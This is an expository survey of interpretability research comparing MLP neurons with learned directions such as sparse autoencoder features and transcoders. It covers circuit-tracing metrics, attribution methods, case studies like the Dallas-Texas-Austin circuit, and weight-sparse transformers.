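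In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a similar separation in full-sized language models. They gave each SAE feature one score for how well it captures a pattern in the input and another for how coherently it affects the output. Few features scored highly on both. When they discarded features with low output scores, steering with SAEs improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. The features that are easiest to describe from the text that activates them are therefore often poor choices for steering.

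## Circuit tracing with neurons and with learned directions

To explain how a model arrives at an answer, a researcher has to find the units that carry a variable, the units that supply it or turn it into an output, and the connections between them. A circuit is a small set of units and connections that accounts for one behaviour. If SAE features are better mediators than neurons, circuits made of SAE features should be smaller or easier to read.

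### How researchers find and score a circuit

A common test case is subject-verb agreement. A language model should score "are" higher than "is" after "The parents", and "is" higher than "are" after "The parent". The measure *m* is how strongly the model favors the correct verb, usually calculated as the correct verb's score minus the incorrect verb's score.

Researchers begin with attribution, which means estimating each unit's indirect effect on *m*. To measure an effect exactly, they would give one unit the value it has on the other prompt and run the model again. Llama 3.1 8B has hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, and each counts as a separate unit at every token, so this would take far too long. The simplest shortcut, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which *m* changes as a unit's value *z* changes:

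estimated change in m = (z2 − z1) × (gradient of m at z1)

The estimate is wrong if the gradient changes between *z*1 and *z*2. Suppose *m* = ReLU(*z* − 2), and the swap raises *z* from 1 to 4. The true change in *m* is 2, but the gradient at *z* = 1 is 0, so the estimate is 0. A slower method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two values. Here the gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, the correct value.

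Researchers then keep the units with the largest estimated effects and ablate all the others, usually by fixing each at its average value over a dataset. If m(C) is the result with only the circuit intact, m(M) the result for the whole model, and m(∅) the result with every unit ablated, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness is the same fraction, measured when researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. For example, suppose *m* is 5 for the whole model and 1 with everything ablated. If *m* is 4.2 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.8. If *m* is 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.1.

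The second score detects redundancy. If a model has two mechanisms that can each produce the right verb, a circuit containing only one of them could be perfectly faithful, but the model would still perform well with that circuit removed. Neither score depends on what the units respond to, so a circuit of polysemantic units can score perfectly on both.

### Smaller circuits with SAE features

Cunningham and colleagues made an early comparison on indirect object identification, the name-completion task that MIB also uses. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence and on a variant with a different correct name. They edited the first run's residual stream one SAE feature at a time, adding each feature's direction multiplied by the difference between its activations in the two runs. An algorithm ordered the features by how much closer each edit brought the model's predictions to those for the variant,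 averaged over 50 examples.

In layer 11, SAE features needed fewer and smaller edits than PCA directions to bring the predictions equally close to the target. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. However, editing all the features in the sparser dictionaries still left the predictions further from the target, because these dictionaries reconstruct activations less accurately. The test did not include neurons, so it shows only that SAE features did better than other learned directions.

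*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE nodes on four forms of subject-verb agreement, some with a distracting noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". In Pythia-70M, about 100 SAE nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 500 SAE nodes and 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few SAE nodes eliminated the behaviour, whereas it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

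Some of those SAE nodes represented reconstruction errors rather than features. An SAE never reconstructs an activation vector completely, and Marks and colleagues treated the missing part of each vector as one extra node. This error node counts as a single unit but can carry information in hundreds of dimensions, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't comparable to a neuron. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely reduced the circuits' faithfulness, while removing those for the MLP and attention outputs did less damage.

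The neurons were also the weakest available kind, because they were coordinates of vectors that have no privileged basis. These were the same vectors the SAEs decompose: the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. A footnote defines a neuron as any coordinate, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity.

Marks and colleagues had to accept low faithfulness to get circuits small enough to label by hand. For sentences with a relative clause, such as "The athlete that the managers like", they studied an 86-node circuit in Pythia and a 223-node circuit in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. The circuits made sense to them. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected where the clause began or ended, and later ones promoted the matching verb form.

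Marks and colleagues also used circuits to correct a biased classifier. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. A person read the SAE features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task (55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma). The researchers abandoned this procedure for neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used labelled data to find the neurons that contributed most to the bias and removed as many neurons as they had features.

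| Units removed | Pythia-70M: profession | Pythia-70M: gender | Gemma 2 2B: profession | Gemma 2 2B: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| SAE features chosen by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SAE features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 80.8% | 53.7% |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |

The table gives the classifier's accuracy on biographies that balance gender and profession. An unbiased classifier would score high on profession and about 50% on gender. The person's choices worked nearly as well as choices based on labels, which is good evidence that readable units are useful. The neuron result is less informative because, if a behaviour involves many times more neurons than SAE features, removing a given number of neurons will reduce it much less than removing the same number of features.

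Other researchers trace circuits with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input, so it can replace the MLP. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found transcoder features significantly more interpretable than SAE features trained on the same model and data. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions. The features of a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs.

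### Smaller circuits with MLP neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the subject-verb agreement test with a stronger neuron baseline. They used Llama 3.1 8B and publicly available SAEs from the Llama Scope collection. For each of the four tasks, they selected units using 300 pairs of prompts and scored the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They changed which neurons they used and how they estimated each one's effect.

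The first change was to use MLP activations instead of MLP outputs. With integrated gradients as the attribution method, this made circuits about 100 times smaller for the same faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because MLP activations have a privileged basis. An active MLP neuron adds a vector to the residual stream that usually has some weight on nearly all 4,096 coordinates. A circuit of MLP activations can include that contribution as one unit, while a circuit of MLP outputs needs a large share of the coordinates to preserve it.

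This closed much of the gap, but SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller. The second change replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) describe as attribution patching with a different rule for passing credit backwards through the network.

An ordinary gradient can assign credit badly when it passes through a nonlinear step. For example, a normalisation step that divides a number by its own size turns 5 into 1. It would turn 5.1 into 1 as well, so the gradient is zero and the number gets no credit, even though the output depends entirely on it. RelP treats the scaling factor, 1/5, as a constant, so the gradient is 1/5 and the number gets a credit of 5 × 1/5 = 1, the whole output. RelP does the same for the MLP's nonlinear function and for attention, where it holds fixed how much each token draws on each other token.

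One more rule deals with MLPs that multiply two numbers, as Llama's do. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the output is 12. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives the first a credit of 3 × 4 = 12 and the second a credit of 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 24. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to the output.

These simplifications make RelP fast. It needs one backward pass through the network, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. It can also be much more accurate than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with exact effects on 100 indirect object identification prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

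With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama 3.1 8B. This closed the gap with SAE features, even though the SAE circuits could again include error nodes, which gave them an advantage. Arora and colleagues used the simplified gradients only to choose the neurons and scored the circuits on the original model, so the simplifications cannot have inflated the result.

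The choice of neurons seems to have been essential, since better attribution alone did not make neuron circuits as small as SAE circuits under the procedure of Marks and colleagues. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed that procedure and applied RelP to Pythia-70M, they still needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour, but only about 100 SAE features to explain most of it.

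Arora and colleagues obtained similar results in two Gemma 2 models and when they selected neurons without the matching prompts. All of these tests used short, formulaic sentences that tested one grammatical rule, so the results may differ for circuits behind more complicated behaviours.

A circuit includes the connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves, so Arora and colleagues also estimated the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They had to keep roughly 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. This is a small share of the model's connections, but far too many for a person to read.

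### Whether the choice of SAE matters

A comparison between neurons and SAE features may depend on which SAE researchers use. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested this with features that respond to one word and its variants. These are about as monosemantic as features get, and anyone can check which word they represent. The researchers subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream and compared the drop in the model's score for that word with the drop from removing other features of similar strength.

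The score fell significantly more in 178 of the 208 layers tested. Cho and colleagues also checked whether the rest of the vector still carried the word by converting the edited vector directly into word predictions and counting how often the word's rank stayed within about twice its original value. A high share of such cases suggests that other features in the same layer carry the same information.

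| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Features whose word kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

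Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role depends on the SAE family, and they describe Llama Scope as differing from the other two families within the same model. But they tested Llama Scope only on the last two models and the other families only on Gemma, so the difference could come from the models. The two SAE families for Gemma 3 1B provide a cleaner comparison. One has a significant effect in about a third of the layers and the other in nearly three quarters. In Gemma 2 2B, the same two families give similar results.

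If Llama Scope features are unusually redundant, an SAE circuit for Llama may need more of them, which would make neurons look better by comparison. Arora and colleagues got similar results with Gemma Scope, so this is a less likely explanation for their main finding. Still, a claim that neurons match "SAE features" applies only to the SAEs tested so far.

### The Dallas, Texas and Austin circuit

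Arora and colleagues then asked whether a circuit of neurons could explain a chain of reasoning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had already traced a circuit for this kind of question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using cross-layer transcoders.

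The procedure had four steps:

1. They used RelP to estimate each MLP neuron's contribution to the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens.
2. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of that total, apart from 12 that were active on every task and told them nothing specific. This left 257.
3. They read the neurons' automatic descriptions, which came from Choi and colleagues, and chose 23 with especially meaningful ones.
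4. They sorted the 23 into six clusters: "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3).

The clusters match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with different units. To test them, Arora and colleagues steered one cluster at a time by multiplying its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six clusters, all except "state", changed the model's top prediction in ways that fit the clusters' names. For example, suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capital of another state.

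Changing the activation of just one neuron from the "say a capital" cluster made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of a larger set of 50 such questions. The neuron was described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. So a single MLP neuron can have a large and understandable effect on a step of reasoning.

The steering results are good evidence that the selected neurons affect the answer. The match with the earlier circuit is weaker evidence, because the researchers hand-picked fewer than one in ten of the traced neurons after Lindsey and colleagues had published the groups to look for. The six-part explanation omits the other 234 neurons, which also passed the attribution threshold.

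*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours by a user of cross-layer transcoders, makes the same observation about the hand-picked neurons. It found most MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B diffuse and hard to interpret. The neurons with the most influence on an answer were easier to read, with peak activations nearly twice as far above their usual level as the average neuron's. In one test, changing a single neuron raised the probability of "Sacramento" from almost zero to 15.4% on a prompt about Dallas. Attribution may therefore pick out unusually readable neurons. If so, the neurons in a circuit are poor evidence about the typical neuron.

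Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They propose improving automatic descriptions and the methods for grouping neurons. A circuit of 200 SAE features would pose much the same problem, although the reader would start with units that get higher interpretability ratings than neurons.

### Sparse circuits of polysemantic neurons

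A circuit can be sparse without consisting of monosemantic units, because a neuron's other meanings may never come up in the task's prompts.

Some of the neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement respond quite cleanly to one concept, such as a neuron in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Others mix related but distinct concepts. A neuron in layer 30 is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. One in layer 19 is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less consistently, on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Choi and colleagues treat positive and negative activations as separate units, which would separate the concepts mixed in each of these two neurons.

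The Dallas clusters also include neurons that don't closely match the cluster names. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

An example from arithmetic is harder to classify. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one good detector for each digit. One of the detectors for 7 separated sums ending in 7 from other sums almost perfectly, but its automatically generated description was about years, such as 2017 and 1797, in passages on US presidents and history.

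Both of those years end in 7, so the neuron may prepare the model to write a 7. It would then be monosemantic by its effect on the output, although a reader who had both results might call it polysemantic. That description would have missed this effect because it was based on the text that activates the neuron, and a reader who had only the description would call the neuron irrelevant to addition.

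### Transcoder features that match neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), the most direct reply from researchers who use transcoders, largely supports Arora and colleagues. It examines 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Shabalin also co-wrote the earlier study that found transcoder features more interpretable than SAE features.

Researchers found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single MLP neurons. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the later layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

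The neuron features also seem to be the most reliable part of a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random seeds and found that, in all but the largest dictionaries, neuron features made up most of those that recurred in both. A dictionary of a million features contained about 22,000 that recurred, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately. They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. The neuron features alone matched the MLP as well as the whole transcoder did (a similarity of about 0.3), while the remaining features reached about 0.05.

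*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found a related pattern in a model built so that the right answer is known. Each MLP output in this model is a sum of a few vectors, one for each active neuron, so dictionary learning succeeds if it recovers the neurons' vectors. On average, the directions a transcoder learned were about 53% more similar to these vectors than the directions an SAE learned from the MLP outputs.

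Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested monosemanticity directly, by measuring how well an automated judge could recognise what activates each unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but their scores dropped noticeably more than the features' scores when the test covered the full range of activity. This agrees with the blind ratings of the one-layer model. It also helps explain why neurons can work well in circuits, since a circuit tends to include neurons when they are strongly active.

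Results for circuits were mixed. Replacing each MLP with its few dozen most active neurons and a small trained correction changed the model's predictions less than replacing it with a transcoder. But in attribution graphs, which are circuits traced for a single prompt, some transcoders, including those from Gemma Scope, explained more of the output than neurons did when both methods used between 10 and 100 units per token.

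Transcoders were clearly better for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the unit that best detected each. The best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. In another example, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, and none stood for "red" alone. The transcoder had features that did, each combining two to four neurons. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that learned directions can resolve real polysemanticity, though they are not sure that the model itself uses those combinations.

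## The published reasons for choosing directions or neurons

The circuit results for MLP neurons appeared in 2026, after most researchers had already turned to directions, so those results could not have influenced the choice. The best evidence of their reasons is what the researchers wrote at the time.

### Polysemantic neurons as the stated motive

The two papers that made SAEs popular in 2023 both start from polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues argue that explaining a network starts with finding the right components, and that neurons, though the obvious candidates, are poor ones because many respond to unrelated inputs. They cite a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cunningham and colleagues open their abstract by calling polysemanticity a roadblock, although they acknowledge that earlier researchers had some success with neurons.

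The toy-model work had suggested three strategies: build models without superposition, use dictionary learning on ordinary models, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues report that they spent a long time on the first, because monosemantic neurons seemed to offer the cleanest basis for later analysis, and turned to a sparse autoencoder after it failed. This is good evidence about their motive, since researchers who wanted directions for some other reason would not have begun by trying to make neurons monosemantic.

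A year earlier, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) also named polysemantic neurons as one of the main reasons to prefer directions to neurons, though it argued that directions are not the right unit either. One of its examples is a neuron in GPT-2 medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, still gives polysemantic neurons as the reason for the shift.

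These statements support a slightly different claim from the survey caption's. The first SAE researchers left neurons because neurons were polysemantic, but they still only hoped, based on the theory of superposition, that directions would be monosemantic. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that researchers first studied superposition in toy models, then borrowed dictionary learning from applied mathematics to look for the directions that the theory predicted.

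After the 2023 ratings were published, monosemanticity could also give other people a reason to adopt directions. In a forum post, a researcher who signs as David recalls that the field "quickly became confident" that SAE features were the right units, though one person's recollection is weak evidence about a whole field. The caption is about popularity, so it fits these later adopters better than the people who developed the method.

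According to Greenspan and colleagues, SAEs also gained support because they represent activations more compactly than principal components or random directions do. This advantage is purely statistical and doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the features.

### Reasons that do not depend on monosemanticity

Cunningham and colleagues give a second reason in their introduction, which is that there is "little reason to expect features to align with the neuron basis" in the residual stream. This would justify looking for directions there even if every MLP neuron were monosemantic. It helps explain why they and Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, but not why Bricken and colleagues looked for directions in MLP activations, which have a privileged basis.

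Researchers also had earlier evidence that networks store concepts along directions. Bricken and colleagues cite 2013 work on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". This works if the difference between the vectors for a male word and its female counterpart is roughly the same for each pair.

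They also cite an apparent counterexample that turned out to support the idea. Li and colleagues trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and could read the colour of each piece from the network's activations only with a non-linear classifier. Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear classifier was enough if it classified each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network did use directions, but they represented a piece's owner rather than its colour.

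This evidence made directions plausible but was not a reason to abandon neurons. A neuron's axis is also a direction, and Bricken and colleagues cite extensive work on interpretable neurons in the same passage.

Other researchers used directions to predict or control behaviour. Mueller and colleagues describe several such methods. A probe is a classifier that learns to detect a chosen property from a network's activations. Concept erasure removes the direction that a probe relies on:

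h_new = h − (d · h) · d

In the two-neuron layer with French along (0.6, 0.8) and football along (0.8, −0.6), an article in French about football might have the vector (7, 1), with a value of 5 for each feature. Erasing French gives (4, −3), where the French value is 0 and the football value is still 5. The researcher can check that the network no longer detects French without having to show that the direction responds only to French in ordinary text.

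Distributed alignment search also selects directions for their effect on the output. Arditi and colleagues did the same in a widely cited 2024 paper, finding one direction in the residual stream that they could use to make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues point out that this direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

Mueller and colleagues present methods such as probes, erasure and DAS partly as a response to polysemantic neurons, but these methods need only a direction that predicts or changes the target. Many are also older than SAEs. According to Barez and colleagues, research with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019. Polysemanticity therefore explains why researchers developed SAEs, but it explains much less of why they used probes, erasure and DAS. The survey's caption attributes the popularity of non-basis-aligned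 mediators in general to monosemanticity alone, which is too simple.

### The argument for leaving neurons

Whatever moved individual researchers, their papers contain an argument that others can assess. It has five premises:

1. To explain a network, researchers must divide its activity into parts that they can understand separately.
2. Neurons are often polysemantic, which makes them poor parts.
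3. The network's concepts lie along directions, and each of these directions is monosemantic.
4. Training an SAE finds these directions.
5. Explanations that use the directions are better than explanations that use neurons, even after counting the extra costs.

The conclusion is that researchers should study learned directions instead of neurons.

Bricken and colleagues argue that a network has to be split into parts that can be understood separately, because the number of states it can be in grows exponentially with its size. Even if each of the 512 neurons in their small model could only be on or off, there would be 2⁵¹² combinations, too many to study one at a time. This is convincing, but a part can be understandable without being monosemantic. Greenspan and colleagues note that people may understand a polysemantic unit well if they know the context. Conversely, a unit may respond to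 exactly one thing that no person recognises. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as a reusable piece of information, whether or not people have a description for it.

Many neurons are polysemantic, but not all. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes layers that contain both polysemantic and monosemantic neurons, and suggests that a network may dedicate individual neurons to its most important or frequent features. Replacing every neuron in such a layer with directions would discard some neurons that are already good units of analysis.

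The premise also depends on how "polysemantic" is defined. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing it affects behaviour related to both. Most evidence about polysemantic neurons addresses only the first condition. A neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, but affects the output only on Korean text, would not be polysemantic under this definition.

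The Arabic-script feature and others like it show that some monosemantic directions exist. They don't show that all of a network's concepts have such directions, which is a much stronger claim. Templeton and colleagues call superposition a useful theory but admit that "it still isn't that tested".

Black and colleagues raise the difficulty that feature directions overlap in superposition, so some of them will respond to several features. In the toy model that stored five features as a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the projection onto each neighbour's direction is cos 72°, or about 0.31. A detector that subtracts 0.31 and sets negative results to zero would not respond to the neighbour. The direction is monosemantic here only when combined with a threshold, which an SAE feature has but a plain linear direction lacks.

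The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns often change with the random seed and the dictionary size, so training an SAE does not reliably find one set of directions that belongs to the network.

The evidence that directions give better explanations than neurons is mixed. People and language models describe SAE features more easily than neurons. But SAE features mostly did no better than residual stream coordinates when researchers tried to change one known fact, and circuits of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues note that researchers adopted learned units for circuits without measuring how much they gained. For example, an influential study of cross-layer transcoders compared them with neurons chosen by how active they were, but did not apply its attribution method to neurons.

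The argument is therefore a good reason to look for alternatives to neurons. Researchers would also have to show that the alternatives are better for the task before concluding that they should stop using neurons.

### What each kind of unit costs

| Unit | How researchers obtain it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Already in the network | Many are polysemantic, and a thorough circuit has too many to read |
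| Directions fitted to a concept (probes, DAS) | Training on labelled examples | Someone has to name the concept first |
| Subspaces with several dimensions | Training on labelled examples, or clustering | Generally harder to find than single directions |
| SAE features | Training on a large set of activations | Reconstruction error, missed cases, and new training for each network |

Mueller and colleagues list three disadvantages of directions. There are infinitely many, so nobody can test them all. Finding good ones usually means adding parameters that are not part of the network. The search can also distort the result, because it depends on random optimisation or a lot of manual work. Neurons avoid all three problems. A researcher can change every neuron in turn and record the effect, without a theory of how the network does the task. Exhaustive testing becomes impractical only for groups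 of neurons, since *n* neurons form 2ⁿ groups.

Arora and colleagues add drawbacks specific to SAEs. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so explanations contain error terms that nobody can interpret. Its features are also subject to splitting and absorption. And because a network changes during training, following its development through 100 saved versions may require training an SAE for each one. The neurons are available in every version without extra training, although a neuron will need a new description if its meaning changes.

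Researchers who use learned directions reply that the infinite search is less of a problem in practice, because an SAE reduces the possible directions to a finite list. They can then test every feature on the list, just as they would test neurons. This answers the objection about searching but not the one about distortion, since a different training run may produce a different list.

Bricken and colleagues respond to the objection about added parameters by arguing that their features' effects on the output provide an independent check, because training did not use those effects. They take no position on whether networks are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. A convenient description needs to be useful and reasonably accurate, but it does not need to be the only correct one.

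Another reply is to build better learned units. David replicated the circuit method of Marks and colleagues in GPT-2 small and examined the most influential SAE feature for each of five prompts. Only two of the five features pointed to the model's most likely next word. For "Make America Great", the top feature promoted capitalised transition words, but the model gave "Again" a probability of 95%. The earlier features that fed into the two successful ones explained very little. David recommended cross-layer transcoders, which model several layers together, rather than a return to neurons. Five prompts are too few to settle the matter, and the project did not test neurons.

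Barez and colleagues similarly regard the limits of current methods as open problems rather than "fundamental barriers". Greenspan and colleagues are more critical of SAEs but still call SAE-based methods the most scalable and principled tools available for finding features.

The main practical problem with using neurons is that thorough circuits are large. Arora and colleagues have since developed an automated system that traces and describes circuits, which they say largely solves this problem.

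### Training models to have interpretable neurons

Researchers could avoid the choice between neurons and directions by training networks whose neurons are easy to interpret. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with softmax linear units, which replace the usual nonlinearity in the MLP. Each value is multiplied by its share in a softmax, a function that gives most of the weight to the largest values:

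output_i = x_i · e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + …)

With two neurons, the input (4, 0) becomes about (3.93, 0), while (4, 4) becomes (2, 2). A feature that uses one neuron keeps nearly all of its strength, while one spread equally over two loses half, and this pushes training toward concentrating features in fewer neurons. In blind tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for about 60% of neurons, up from 35%. But the researchers also saw signs that the change made some features easier to see by hiding others more deeply.

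Bricken and colleagues later concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic, because the cross-entropy loss favours polysemantic neurons even without superposition. They had expected models without superposition to perform badly but still be useful for research. After their experiments, they called the architectural approach "more fundamentally non-viable".

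In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the connections between neurons sparse instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also mildly limited activity, leaving about one activation in four nonzero.

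This constraint also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream's axes would make nearly all the zeros in the neighbouring matrices nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that some of the stream's coordinates stand for recognisable concepts.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it to a set standard with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

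The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One MLP neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so a person could check them all.

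The researchers used a circuit for nested lists to predict an error they had not yet seen. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05, so the model should misjudge the depth of a long list. The model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible description would be.

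These results fit the narrow claim by Bricken and colleagues that language models cannot be fully monosemantic. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes in their circuits kept a single meaning across the whole training distribution. Their models also use cross-entropy loss, so the reasons Bricken and colleagues gave for polysemantic neurons may still apply. But the results suggest that Bricken and colleagues gave up on the approach too early, since partly monosemantic models have proved useful for research. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study in detail because they looked simple, so more complicated behaviour may be much harder to read.

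*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea from neurons to single weights. It reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models, a far larger fraction than in dense models. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. In a model where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, those zeros alone would put the interpretable share of all weights above 99%, so the informative figure is the share of non-zero weights that people can interpret.

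The main drawback of weight-sparse models is the computation they require. Gao and colleagues say these models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The 2026 conference listing for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as a challenge. To study existing models, the researchers also trained sparse models alongside "bridges", small learned maps that translate between a sparse model's activations and a dense one's. A bridge resembles an SAE whose features are the sparse model's coordinates, so this approach reintroduces learned directions and their reconstruction errors.

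### Features that need more than one direction

Some researchers think a single direction is too simple a unit. Mueller and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2024), who found that language models represent the days of the week and months of the year as circles.

The days of the week could lie on a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day another 360/7 (about 51) degrees around. Each day's coordinates would be the cosine and sine of its angle. Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 along the cosine axis, so that direction alone cannot distinguish them. The two coordinates together identify every day, and moving two days later is the same rotation from any starting day.

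An SAE could still describe this circle with seven features, one pointing at each day. With a threshold just above 0.62, each feature would respond only to its own day, so all seven would be monosemantic. But a list of them would not show that the days form a circle or that the model can add days by rotating. A set of monosemantic directions can therefore leave out the structure that a researcher most needs to explain a calculation.

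Templeton and colleagues consider features with several dimensions "quite plausible". Barez and colleagues go further and define a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and affects how the model uses it, including curves and surfaces as well as lines. Mueller and colleagues recommend more research on non-linear structures, partly because non-linear methods for erasing concepts tend to work better than linear ones. They also note that researchers have studied these structures much less than directions.

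Black and colleagues had proposed a more radical alternative in 2022. They start from the fact that each neuron in a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a region where it is on and a region where it is off. Together, the neurons cut the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the network behaves like a linear function plus a constant.

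The meaning of a direction can change with the strength of the activation. Suppose the next layer has two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 2), where x is the activation's strength. They output (1, 0) when x is 1 and (3, 1) when x is 3, which is a different direction because the second neuron is now active. Black and colleagues increased the strength of an image classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar without changing their direction, and the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

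"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" concludes that directions "are not in general monosemantic", and that a direction has a reliable meaning only within some range. Its experiments on image classifiers and language models suggest that groups of neighbouring polytopes can be monosemantic even where a direction is not, and that boundaries between polytopes tend to reflect boundaries between concepts.

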